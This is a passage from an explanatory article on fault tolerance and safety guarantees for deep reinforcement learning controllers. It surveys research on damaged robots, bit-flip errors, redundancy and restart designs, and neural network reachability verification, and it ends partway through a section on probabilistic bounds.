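# Fault tolerance for deep reinforcement learning controllers, and why safety and performance are seldom proved together

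## Learned controllers, faults and the two kinds of guarantee

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A drone's controller uses the drone's tilt to set the speed of its four motors, and a car's controller uses the car's position in its lane to set the steering. Engineers usually write the rule that connects measurements to commands. In reinforcement learning, a computer program finds the rule by trial and error, and in *deep* reinforcement learning, the rule is a neural network. These controllers keep legged robots upright on rough ground and have beaten human champions at drone racing. They can also fail badly when a sensor breaks, a situation arises that training never covered, a command comes too late, or the computer makes a mistake.

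Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when part of it has gone wrong. For a learned controller, "acceptably" covers both safety (the machine does no harm) and performance (the machine does its job). Researchers have proved a good deal about safety and less about performance, and they have seldom proved both for the same machine.

### How a learned policy controls a machine

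At every time step the controller receives an observation, such as joint angles or a camera image, and issues an action, such as a torque for each motor. The learned policy is the neural network that maps the one to the other. During training a second program scores each step with a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

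$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.97, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 5 percent of its undiscounted value, compared with 37 percent when γ = 0.99. Every run is partly random, so training aims to maximize the expected return, the average over many runs.

Most of the theory rests on the Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a delivery drone on a grid. When the drone flies north, it reaches the next cell with probability *p*, and the wind pushes it into a building with probability 1 − *p*. A real robot rarely has access to its full state, so *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses a partially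 observable MDP, in which the policy has to work from imperfect sensor readings. This model reduces to the ordinary MDP when the sensors deliver the full state without noise. A proof about an ordinary MDP therefore assumes perfect sensing, an assumption that a sensor fault violates.

Trial and error on a real machine is slow and breaks things, so most training happens in simulation. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used a single graphics card to train humanoid robots to walk, running thousands of simulated copies in parallel. Their reward had fewer than ten terms. The main one rewarded following a commanded speed and turning rate; others gave a bonus for each step without a fall and penalized a leaning torso, crossed feet and jerky commands. The simulator varied friction, body mass and action delay, and pushed the robot every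 five to ten seconds, or every one to three in the harder setting. The team then ran policies trained this way on real robots.

In that reward, staying upright is one term among several, so training can trade it against walking speed. Raising the penalty for a fall increases the speed needed to offset one, but it doesn't forbid falling. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states more generally that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee safety during or after learning, even when the reward punishes unsafe actions.

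### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines terms for breakdown that are meant to apply to all computing systems. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. If a wire in a drone's tilt sensor breaks, the broken wire is the fault, the wrong tilt value in memory is the error, and the crash is the failure. A fault can lie dormant for years before it causes an error, and many errors never lead to failures. Fault tolerance means avoiding failures while faults are present, as opposed to preventing or removing the faults.

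For learned controllers, the term "fault" has to cover any defect or disturbance in the plant (the machine under control), the sensors, the computer, the timing or the policy.

Broken actuators and sensors are the most familiar faults. A motor can seize outright, but much of the damage is gradual. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that motors deliver less torque as battery voltage drops, that wear changes the stiffness and play in the joints, and that simulators seldom include either effect. To model such faults, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends giving each failure a probability, because assuming that sensors never fail is too optimistic and assuming that they always fail leaves nothing useful to compute.

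A controller can receive an input unlike anything in its training data, usually called an out-of-distribution input, even when no part is broken. A neural network still produces an action, as it does for any input, and that action may look normal.

Differences between simulation and reality often produce such inputs. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a policy's expected returns in them. A policy that is robust to the differences can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. A small reality gap can also come with a large performance gap, since training may settle on behaviour that scores well only because of a flaw in the simulator. *PolySim* (2025) shows how much the choice of simulator can matter. A humanoid policy trained in the simulator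 IsaacGym, with randomized physical parameters, succeeded in every trial in another simulator, Genesis, but in only 10 percent of trials in a third, MuJoCo. Training in both IsaacGym and IsaacSim left the MuJoCo figure at 10 percent, and adding Genesis raised it to 100 percent. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, all five tested policies did better in simulation than on the real arm, although their ranking stayed the same. None of the five was trained by reinforcement learning, so the result is evidence about simulators in general more than about the training method.

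A late answer is a fault, even if it would have been right a moment earlier. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking...*, trained a driving policy in a simulator without delays and then added random ones. The probability that the car left its lane was 0.6 percent at an average delay of 0.10 seconds and 28 percent at 0.30 seconds. Training the policy to allow for the longest delay it might face would make the car drive slowly and brake early all the time, even though such delays are rare.

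Errors can also arise in the computer itself. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) distinguishes permanent faults, such as manufacturing defects, from transient ones, in which a disturbance changes a stored value once. In its experiments, the harm depended on the structure of the network, the number format and the position of the faulty bit. The effect also depends on which part of the system is hit. *CREATE* (2026) corrupted the arithmetic of a robot's high-level planner and low-level controller, and the errors distorted the planner's internal rescaling of numbers much more than the controller's. Many experimenters imitate hardware errors by flipping one bit at a time, which may be too easy a test. In the simulated circuits of *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of a production-class graphics processor, single-bit flips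 made up a minority of the bit-flip errors.

Finally, the policy can choose a bad action even when every sensor works, the input is ordinary and the answer is on time, because training stopped too early or the reward left out something that mattered. The general vocabulary of fault tolerance covers this case, since Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for. Duplicating the hardware does not help, because two copies of the network make the same mistake.

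*Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) is about keeping a training cluster running when its graphics processors fail. This is a different problem, because the faults occur in the computers that produce a policy, not in a machine that the policy controls.

### Reachable sets and invariant sets

Safety proofs mostly concern sets of states. The reachable set contains all states that a system can enter from given starting states within a given time. An invariant set is one that the system never leaves under a given controller.

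Suppose a car is heading for a wall. Its state is its distance *d* from the wall in metres and its speed *v* in metres per second. The brakes can reduce its speed by at most 5 metres per second every second, and the engine can increase it by at most 2. If *d* = 30 and *v* = 20, the car covers 17.5 metres in the next second under full braking and 21 metres at full throttle, so it ends the second between 9 and 12.5 metres from the wall. No state in this one-second reachable set is a collision, but the car will still hit the wall because it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second.

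An invariant set corrects this shortsightedness. The stopping distance is *v*²/10, and under full braking it shrinks at the same rate as the distance to the wall, *d*, so the difference between them stays constant. A car that starts with *d* > *v*²/10 and brakes fully therefore keeps *d* > *v*²/10 and never touches the wall. With full braking as the trusted fallback, these states are an example of a recoverable set, which *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes as an invariant set of safe states from which the safety controller is sure to keep the system safe.

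The result depends on the braking force. If a fault halves it, the stopping distance doubles to *v*²/5, and a car with *d* just above *v*²/10 crashes even though the original proof is correct. A proof that covers the fault has to assume the weaker brakes, so it certifies a smaller set of states.

### Three strengths of safety guarantee

"Safe" can mean different things in different theorems. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) sort these meanings by strength in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. They write each safety requirement as a function *c* of the state, the action and the random disturbance, with *c* ≤ 0 when the machine meets the requirement. For a car that must stay at least a metre from obstacles, *c* could be one metre minus the distance to the nearest obstacle.

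In the strongest version, *c* ≤ 0 holds at every step of every run. A proof of this has to assume a worst case, such as a largest possible gust of wind.

The middle version allows violations but limits their probability by requiring Pr(*c* ≤ 0) ≥ *p*. Brunke and colleagues state this condition for each time step. If the risks at each step are independent, a machine that satisfies it with *p* = 0.999 has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a violation. Over an unlimited run, the same fixed risk per step makes a violation certain. This is why many probabilistic guarantees cover a finite period, such as a mission or the life of a battery.

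The weakest version bounds an average. The expected total of the safety cost over a run must stay within a budget *d*:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c_k\Big] \le d$$

Researchers in reinforcement learning often use this form because an expected cost has the same mathematical structure as an expected return. Brunke and colleagues class it with the constraints that a method only encourages. A budget of one violation per run, on average, permits a machine that commits no violations in 99 runs and 100 in the next. Small budgets are more informative. If the cost counts violations and its expected value is at most 0.01, then the probability of any violation during the run is also at most 0.01, which is a bound of the middle kind.

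All three versions hold only for the model used in the proof. Brunke and colleagues note that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem statement. For example, even the strongest kind of theorem doesn't apply when a car's brakes fail if its proof assumes working brakes. A modest probability bound still applies in that case if its model includes brake failure.

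### Performance, and the joint guarantee

A performance guarantee bounds the return from below. In the simplest form, the expected return of the running system is at least a fixed number *L*. The other common form compares the system with safe policies. Miller and colleagues call a policy safe if the probability of an unsafe run is zero, and their benchmark is the highest expected reward that safe policies can attain or get arbitrarily close to. The guarantee is then that the running system falls short of this value by at most ε. The restriction to safe policies matters because the highest return of all may belong to a policy that takes forbidden risks. Either guarantee can hold without being useful. *L* may be so low that a useless machine meets it, and if the only safe policy is to stand still, a machine that stands still has a shortfall of zero.

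Neither a safety guarantee nor a performance guarantee implies the other. For example, a parked car meets the strongest of the safety conditions because it never hits the wall under any disturbance its brakes can hold, but its return is zero if the reward is the distance travelled.

At the other extreme, the learned policy always drives. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 per step, crashes at step 200 with a penalty of 100, and earns nothing after that. With γ = 0.97, its return is 33.0, while a car that drives forever without crashing gets 33.3. A theorem placing the learned policy within 1 percent of the best safe return would therefore be true of a car that crashes on every run. A larger penalty or a discount factor closer to 1 would widen the difference, but then whether the policy counts as safe would depend on how someone chose those two numbers.

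A joint guarantee is a proof that bounds both safety violations and loss of performance for the same running system. An engineer might prove that a car with an emergency brake never collides, and separately that the learned policy without the brake comes close to the best return. These proofs do not form a joint guarantee because they concern different systems. Once the brake intervenes, the car visits different states and collects different rewards, and an over-cautious brake may stop the car from moving at all, even if the learned policy drives well. The performance bound must therefore hold with every protective component in place and, for a fault-tolerant system, under the same faults as the safety bound.

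Su and colleagues propose a way to check both safety and performance in one model of a system with delays. They maintain that existing fault-tolerance methods for deep reinforcement learning lack the formal means to analyse the two together in real time. That claim depends largely on the restriction to real time, because Miller and colleagues had already classed two methods, their own and shielding (which blocks unsafe actions), as both safe and optimal for systems with finitely many states and no deadlines. They included shielding only on the condition that the shield is present during training, because a shield added afterwards is not guaranteed to preserve the best return. Joint guarantees therefore exist, but it remains an open question what each assumes about the model, the faults and timing, and how many of those assumptions a physical machine can satisfy.

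## Training the policy to withstand faults

The most direct way to make a learned controller fault-tolerant is to build the tolerance into its policy. Control engineers distinguish passive from active fault tolerance. *Fault Tolerant Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Model Reference Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a passive controller as a single fixed controller that copes with both the healthy and the faulty machine, and an active controller as one that monitors the machine's health and changes its control law after it detects a fault. Passive tolerance is simpler but conservative, because the controller always has to allow for faults that are absent most of the time. A driving policy trained for the longest possible delay is conservative for the same reason.

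### One policy for the healthy and the damaged machine

In the passive approach, the training program introduces random faults into the simulated machine. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, did this for Kyon, a four-legged robot that weighs 68 kilograms and has 12 motorized joints. In each simulated run of up to 20 seconds, the program picks a joint at random and, from a random moment on, multiplies its torque by an efficiency factor. Each joint's factor starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.0125 whenever the robot follows its commands well enough with that joint impaired and does not crash, so the policy is trained on partial failures before total ones. A joint loses all power only after at least 20 such runs.

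The policy receives no signal that a joint has failed, so it must infer this from its last three sets of sensor readings. A second network, the critic, does receive the fault status. It estimates future return and is used only during training. An extra training term pulls the policy's internal summary of its readings towards the critic's. Most of the benefit came from adding one past set of readings to the current set, which suggests that the change from one step to the next is enough to reveal a failed joint.

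To test the result, the team put 1,024 simulated robots on the stepped terrain used in training and, after five seconds, cut power to one random joint in each. They measured how closely each robot followed its commands and how long it survived in the remaining 20 seconds. Knee faults were generally the hardest. After one, the robot often switched to walking on three legs, whereas a leg with a failed hip joint could still help it balance. The physical robot also kept walking on flat ground when a rear knee lost power. All of these tests used the kind of fault the policy had trained on, a loss of power in one joint, so they provide little evidence about how it would handle a locked joint or two joints failing together.

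Other work covers more faults, but still only those chosen in advance. *FT-WBC* (2026) describes earlier research on legged robots this way and adds that the problem is harder for a robot with an arm. The arm shifts the robot's weight, and the body must lean for the arm to reach things, so a policy that only keeps the robot walking may leave the arm useless.

Training can include sensor errors in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues trained a policy on a simplified model of a submarine reactor's cooling loop that has lost its pumps. The policy switches heaters, which stand in for reactor power, on and off. Its reward is the number of heaters that are on, minus a penalty when the water exceeds a temperature limit. During training, the program shifted the temperature readings by up to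 1 kelvin, in whichever direction made the policy's choice of action least certain. As the errors grew, this policy lost reward more slowly than an ordinary one, but the temperature still crossed the limit once the errors were far enough above the training level.

A policy may also tolerate faults it never encountered in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Dally (2021) trained a controller on a detailed simulation of a healthy Cessna Citation 500 business jet and then tested it on six failures. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, adds a bonus to the reward for randomness in the policy's actions, which makes the policy explore more. One network converts the altitude error into a desired pitch angle, and another moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder. On the healthy aircraft, the average tracking error through a series of climbing turns was 2.64 percent of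 the range of the commanded signals.

The aircraft stayed stable in all six cases, but the loss of tracking varied widely:

- With the ailerons 70 percent less effective, the controller more than doubled their deflection and followed the commanded roll almost as well as before.
- With the rudder jammed at 15 degrees, the aircraft still climbed as commanded, but its roll angle was off by about 15 degrees and its pitch angle by about 5.
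- Ice on the wings led to an altitude error of 20 metres and a speed 13 percent lower than without ice. On the healthy aircraft the altitude error had been at most 15 metres.
- After 300 kilograms of cargo slid to the back of the cabin, the aircraft had trouble descending.

The other two failures were a restricted elevator, which had little effect on tracking, and partial loss of the horizontal tail, which caused large pitch and altitude errors.

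Dally also trained a new controller on each failed aircraft. In five of the six cases, the new controller did no better than the original, which was trained on the healthy aircraft. Dally attributes this to the difficulty of learning to fly a damaged aircraft. The comparison was uneven, because the new controller took over partway through the same flight. In the elevator test, it had to begin a climb with the failure already present. Dally attributes the original controller's tolerance to the randomness of its policy and the ability of neural networks to generalize, but did not test another algorithm on the same failures. Training was also unreliable. Even on the healthy aircraft, only 7 of 27 attempts produced a controller with an average error below 5 percent.

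### Estimating the fault and adapting to it

An active controller needs an estimate of what has gone wrong. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, describe the condition of a robot by a list of numbers *h*, one for each joint, where 1 means healthy and 0 means dead. If the policy commands an action *a*, the robot carries out

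$$a^{e}_j = h_j\, a_j$$

for each joint *j*. A second network estimates *h* from the last ten observations and actions, so a joint that barely moves under a strong command gets a low number. The policy receives this estimate along with its usual observation and can shift effort to the healthier joints. In simulation the true values are known, so the program can correct the estimator during training. On a real robot only the estimate would be available.

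The experiment compared this design with a policy trained without degradation and with a passive one, trained on degraded joints but given no estimate of their health. The tests set between zero and three of the six joints of a simple walker, or between one and eight of the 12 joints of the robots Go2 (four legs) and Cassie (two legs), to 70, 50, 30 or 0 percent of normal. Average returns over three training runs, and success rates for a robot arm with up to four degraded joints, were as follows:

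| Task | Trained without degradation | Trained on degraded joints | With health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Passive training helped Go2, made little difference to the walker, and left the arm slightly worse. The estimate accounted for most of the improvement. These figures compare policies under the same faults, so they do not measure how much return each robot lost to the damage. Estimation was also made easier because the test faults followed the same rule as the training faults, multiplying the motor's command by a fraction. A real motor that sticks or responds late does not follow that rule.

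A designer can also train several policies and choose among them instead of adjusting one. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) compares expert policies for particular faults with a single policy on a four-legged robot. It considers four conditions: no failure, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs, which force the robot to drag its body. The robot's left-right symmetry makes further cases redundant, but the list must still include the fault that occurs.

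A learned policy can also have the smaller job of tuning conventional controllers. In *Adaptive Model-based Control with Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerance*, Bhan, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas use conventional controllers to fly a simulated drone with eight rotors. A filter estimates the electrical resistance of a motor, which rises as the motor weakens. The policy uses this estimate to set four gains, which determine how strongly the position controllers respond to an error. Training failed to converge when the size of the fault varied at random, so the team trained first on a motor with three times its normal resistance and then on an even mix of three and eight times. The adapted controller tracked much better than the fixed one when the fault was large, even with errors in the estimated resistance, but its median error was worse on small faults. Bhan and colleagues suggest using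 it only after the filter detects a large fault, which makes the result depend on the filter and on the threshold for a large fault.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also prove a result about their active controller, which steers a simulated surface vessel with a faulty turn-rate sensor. The controller adds a learned correction to a conventional control signal. An observer, a small program that runs a simplified model of the vessel alongside the real one, estimates how far the vessel's motion departs from the model. Sensor noise, the sensor fault and any model error remaining after the learned correction disturb this estimate. The proof shows that the estimation error stays within a limit that depends on the size of the sensor fault, provided that the learned correction fully compensates for the model error. This condition is hard to guarantee because it assumes that training has succeeded. The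 result also bounds only the estimation error, not collisions or return.

### Blending classical controllers

A classical fault-tolerant system identifies the fault and then switches to a controller designed for it, so it loses time and has no answer to a fault that nobody foresaw. Sohège, Quiñones-Grueiro and Provan, in *Unknown Fault Tolerant Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, run several classical controllers at once and train a policy to mix their outputs. If controller *i* issues the command ω*ᵢ*, the machine receives

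$$\omega = \sum_i \varphi_i\,\omega_i, \qquad 0 \le \varphi_i \le 1, \qquad \sum_i \varphi_i = 1,$$

where the learned policy chooses the weights φ*ᵢ*.

The simulated four-rotor drone has two controllers, one that reacts aggressively to an error and one that reacts smoothly. In training, randomly chosen rotors lost 20 to 50 percent of their speed for a tenth of a second at a time. In the test, the drone flew a diamond-shaped path for a minute, and every five seconds a random rotor lost 50 percent of its speed. The faults were "unknown" in that the controller received no signal identifying the failed rotor, but their type and size were within the range covered in training.

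Without faults, every version had an average tracking error of about 48.9 centimetres. With faults, the blend's error rose to 50.3. A conventional system that switched from the smooth to the aggressive controller once the drone was two metres off course averaged 55.6, but the aggressive controller alone, with no learning, averaged 50.1. The blend settled with less oscillation in a sample run, so it may be worth having, but the experiment gives no evidence that learning improved average tracking.

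Sohège and colleagues also argue that blending is safe if the underlying controllers are, because the mixed command always lies between theirs. This does not hold in general. Suppose a drone is flying towards a tree, and one controller would pass it on the left and the other on the right. Both are safe, but an equal mix of their commands would fly the drone into the tree.

### Errors in the computer

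The computer that runs the policy can also be faulty. Researchers study this by deliberately corrupting values in the network. As *FRL-FI* (2022) explains, they can alter the weights once, before the run, because the weights stay fixed after training. They have to alter the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for each input, during the run.

*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* found that temporary bit flips in a drone navigation network did more harm in weights than in activations, because the network uses each weight many times and one error reaches many results. Permanent faults in activations ruined the flight altogether. Errors in the early layers mattered less than errors in the last layers, because later operations in the early layers discard many values, while the last layers feed almost directly into the action.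 In a simpler grid world, an error that affected a single decision had a negligible effect because the policy could correct its course at the next step.

The number format determines how far one flipped bit can move a value. In the 16-bit formats the study compared, flipping the highest whole-number bit changes the value by 512 when there are ten such bits, but by only 8 when there are four. The format with four whole-number bits was consistently more resilient, and its range was wide enough for this network's weights.

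For a range check, engineers record the smallest and largest values in each layer after training. While the policy runs, the system skips any calculation that involves a value more than 10 percent outside that range. When bits in the weights were flipped, the check doubled the success rate in the grid world and lengthened the drone's average flight before a collision by 39 percent. It increased running time by less than 3 percent. The check misses any wrong value that stays within these limits.

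Training with bit errors present can also help. When some memory bits were stuck at 0 or 1 throughout training, the policy often learned to work around them. The network still worked with up to 0.7 percent of bits stuck at 0 but failed with 0.2 percent stuck at 1, because most bits in its weights were already 0. The researchers then made the program try more random actions whenever the reward dropped suddenly. This made almost all temporary errors in the first 800 of 1,000 training episodes harmless, but reduced the damage from permanent errors by only about 10 percent. A policy that has adapted to one chip's stuck bits is not prepared in this way for a chip with different defects.

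Errors can last longer in a controller that keeps learning while it works. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, studied Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated return *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s* and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

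Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ the next state, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. An ordinary wrong value fades as new experience replaces it. But if a hardware error turns an entry into infinity, the term (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) is also infinite, and further experience cannot lower it. The error can also spread, because the estimate for a state depends on the estimates for the states that follow it. In a simulation of a traffic-light controller, one infinite value increased the vehicles' accumulated waiting time 148-fold, although it corrupted less than 4 percent of the table. A variant of Q-learning designed for uncertain environments gave no protection, because it was built on the assumption that the computer itself works.

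The classical remedy is redundancy. Slooff and colleagues kept three copies of the table and let a majority vote settle each value. If each copy of a value is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

For *p* = 0.01 this is about 0.0003. In the traffic simulation, the vote corrected every error that the researchers injected. However, the three copies are not fully independent, because they all receive the same reward signal and an error there reaches all of them. The code that counts the votes has no backup, and a disturbance could still halt the device. Redundancy also requires extra hardware and energy, which small drones can rarely spare. Error-correcting memory adds less overhead than full duplication, but *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) notes that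 it typically cannot repair several flipped bits at once.

Another remedy is to restart the computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that reloads all its software from read-only memory, which can be quick on a small embedded computer. In each control cycle, a simple verified controller computes a safe command and places it in the output buffer. A complex controller, which is where a learned policy would go, then computes its own command, and a verified decision module replaces the safe command only if the new one is acceptable. A hardware timer called a watchdog restarts the computer unless a monitoring program confirms in time that the verified controller has finished.

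The machine keeps moving during a restart, so the proof must show that the restart and the repeated calculations finish before the verified controller's next deadline. In one example with three tasks, the schedule meets every deadline without faults, but a single restart makes one task miss its deadline even if the restart takes no time.

Unlike the experiments with learned policies, this design comes with a safety guarantee. The guarantee assumes that sensor readings are correct, that successive faults are far enough apart, and that a fault can stop the verified programs from producing output but cannot make them produce a wrong one. A restart does not fix a badly trained policy, because the computer reloads the same weights. If a flipped bit makes the policy issue a bad command on time, the watchdog does not react, and safety depends on the decision module.

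### Why the evidence is empirical

Apart from the timing analysis and the result about the vessel's observer, the only evidence for these methods is experiments on selected faults, which can be a tiny fraction of the possible ones. For the six-jointed walker, Zhang, Wang and Zuo tested all 1,545 combinations of up to three degraded joints at four levels of degradation. For a robot with 12 joints, eight of them degraded, they tested 256 of about 32 million combinations. Even the full list would leave out intermediate levels, intermittent faults and joints that lock. More runs would reduce the statistical uncertainty about the faults in the sample, but not about other kinds of fault.

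There is also a theoretical obstacle, which Bhan and colleagues point out. The usual guarantee of an optimal policy requires transition probabilities and rewards that do not change over time. A fault changes the transition probabilities, so a policy that was optimal for the healthy machine may not be optimal, or even adequate, for the damaged one. They conclude that learning direct control for fault tolerance "is not theoretically feasible". That conclusion is too strong, because a designer can include the machine's health in the state, so that a motor failure becomes one more transition with a fixed probability. The transition probabilities then stay the same over time, and the guarantee can apply again.

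That repair requires the model to list every fault and its probability, and a fault missing from the list changes the dynamics just as before. The policy must also take the machine's health as input, which no sensor measures directly. An estimate like that of Zhang, Wang and Zuo can be used in practice, but a proof would have to account for its errors. Even if an optimal policy exists, training may not find it, as Dally's success rate of 26 percent illustrates.

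Supporters of these methods can reply that a proof about a model is little use when nobody has a good model of the damaged machine. Montana and colleagues make this case for the reactor. The equations for boiling and condensing water are hard to write down, while a learning algorithm needs only a simulator it can query. They acknowledge that the simulator must still reflect the real system accurately, and that the method gives up the guarantees of conventional control. Dally's result is stronger on this point because the controller coped with six failures without a model of a failed aircraft, although it needed a detailed model of the healthy one.

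Supporters can also plausibly argue that a tolerant policy preserves more performance than handing over to a fallback controller, but few of the experiments test this. Kyon keeps walking on three legs where a cautious fallback might make it sit down, and a submarine is better off with its reactor running at reduced power than shut down. The studies of legged robots compare learned policies with one another, and Bhan and colleagues compare theirs with an unadapted controller. Sohège and colleagues included a switch to a second controller. Their blend beat the switch by about five centimetres, but so did using the second controller all the time.

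## Proving properties of the trained network

A policy can pass every test and still respond dangerously to some input. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies to steer a particle to a target and examined the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials. They also ran a verifier, a program that either finds an input for which the policy breaks a stated rule or proves that none exists. For each of the five, it found inputs that would make the policy steer into a wall. In a separate measurement, the same policies had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 percent.

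That verifier checked single decisions, and Corsi and colleagues used its results to decide where a shield has to be active. But a single bad decision may be harmless, and a crash can follow from a series of decisions that were each reasonable. Most proofs about controllers therefore cover the closed loop, in which each command changes the state and the new state is the network's next input.

### Following a box of states through the loop

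Suppose a cart stands *x* metres past its parking mark, somewhere between 0 and 2 metres, and there is a wall 2.5 metres past the mark. At each step a small network moves the cart by *u* metres:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, \qquad u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

ReLU(*z*), a standard unit in neural networks, equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. This network moves the cart back by *x* metres when *x* is between 0 and 1, and by 1 metre when *x* is larger. Wherever the cart starts, it is at most 1 metre past the mark after one step and exactly on the mark after two steps.

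A verifier can't try every starting point, so it works with a whole box of states at once (in one dimension, an interval). The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each operation separately:

1. For *x* in [0, 2], the first unit's output lies in [0, 2] and the second's in [0, 1].
2. The command *u* therefore lies between −2 and 1.
3. Adding this to *x* puts the new position between −2 and 3.

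The second step starts from [−2, 3]. The units now lie in [0, 3] and [0, 2], the command in [−3, 2], and the position in [−5, 5].

| Method | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0 to 2 | −2 to 3 | −5 to 5 |
| Linear bounds | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |

Each interval contains all the true positions, so the cart would certainly be safe if every interval excluded the wall. But the first interval extends past the wall, so the analysis is inconclusive even though the cart only moves away from the wall.

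The problem arises because interval arithmetic does not track which values can occur together. A command of 1 would require the first unit to output 0 while the second outputs 1, and no single *x* produces both. If the verifier splits the starting box into [0, 1] and [1, 2] and treats each separately, the positions after one step lie in [−1, 2], which excludes the wall.

Linear bounds, the last row of the table, keep the connection to *x*. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier uses them. If the input *z* of a ReLU can lie anywhere between −*a* and *b*, its output satisfies

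$$0 \le \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{b\,(z+a)}{a+b}$$

For the cart's second unit, *z* = *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the output is at most *x*/2. The first unit outputs *x*, because *x* is never negative. The new position is therefore *x* − *x* + ReLU(*x* − 1) = ReLU(*x* − 1), which lies between 0 and *x*/2. Since *x* is at most 2, this gives [0, 1], the true set of new positions. From any position in that set, the second unit outputs 0 and the cart lands on the mark.

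In a larger network, the verifier substitutes such bounds backwards, layer by layer, until they depend only on the input. One pass takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient in training. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the box and repeats the pass on each part, a procedure called branch-and-bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these sub-boxes at once.

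The analysis also loses information between steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) distinguishes concrete reachability, which passes only a box from one step to the next, from symbolic reachability, which carries the linear bounds across several steps. The box is especially loose when the set of states rotates, as it does when a vehicle turns. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area, so ten such turns would enlarge the box about a thousandfold even if the true set never grew.

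Computing the exact set avoids this growth, but *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the set's description becomes larger with the number of undecided ReLUs, those that may be on or off. That number depends on the sizes of the starting set and the network and on the number of steps, so the paper's method approximates once the description reaches a chosen limit.

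Akinwande and colleagues tested their tool, CLIPPER, and five others on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. CLIPPER solved ten, more than any other tool, but it proved the requirement in only six of them. In the other four, including a 12-variable aircraft, the requirement was false and CLIPPER only computed a reachable set. The two largest problems with a proved requirement had six state variables each. In one, a car had to keep its distance for 50 steps (5 seconds), which took half a second to verify. In the other, a rotating body had to avoid unsafe states for 30 steps.

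No tool solved a 12-variable quadrotor problem over 50 steps, and none solved a spacecraft docking problem. The docking problem has only four variables and linear motion, so the number of variables isn't the only obstacle. The networks in these tests had between 50 and about 500 hidden units.

These proofs also treat time as a series of separate steps and don't cover the moments between them. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) covers those moments by bounding the network's command, holding it constant for one control interval, and bounding the machine's continuous motion during that interval.

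### Bounding the probability of failure

If a fault can occur at any step, the worst case may be a crash, and then a worst-case analysis cannot prove the controller safe. A bound on the probability of failure may still be useful. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) computes such bounds for policies with unreliable actuators. Its method, MOSAIC, needs an exact model of the machine, a policy that chooses from a finite list of actions, and a fault model. The fault model gives the probability that, for example, the machine skips a command or carries it out twice.

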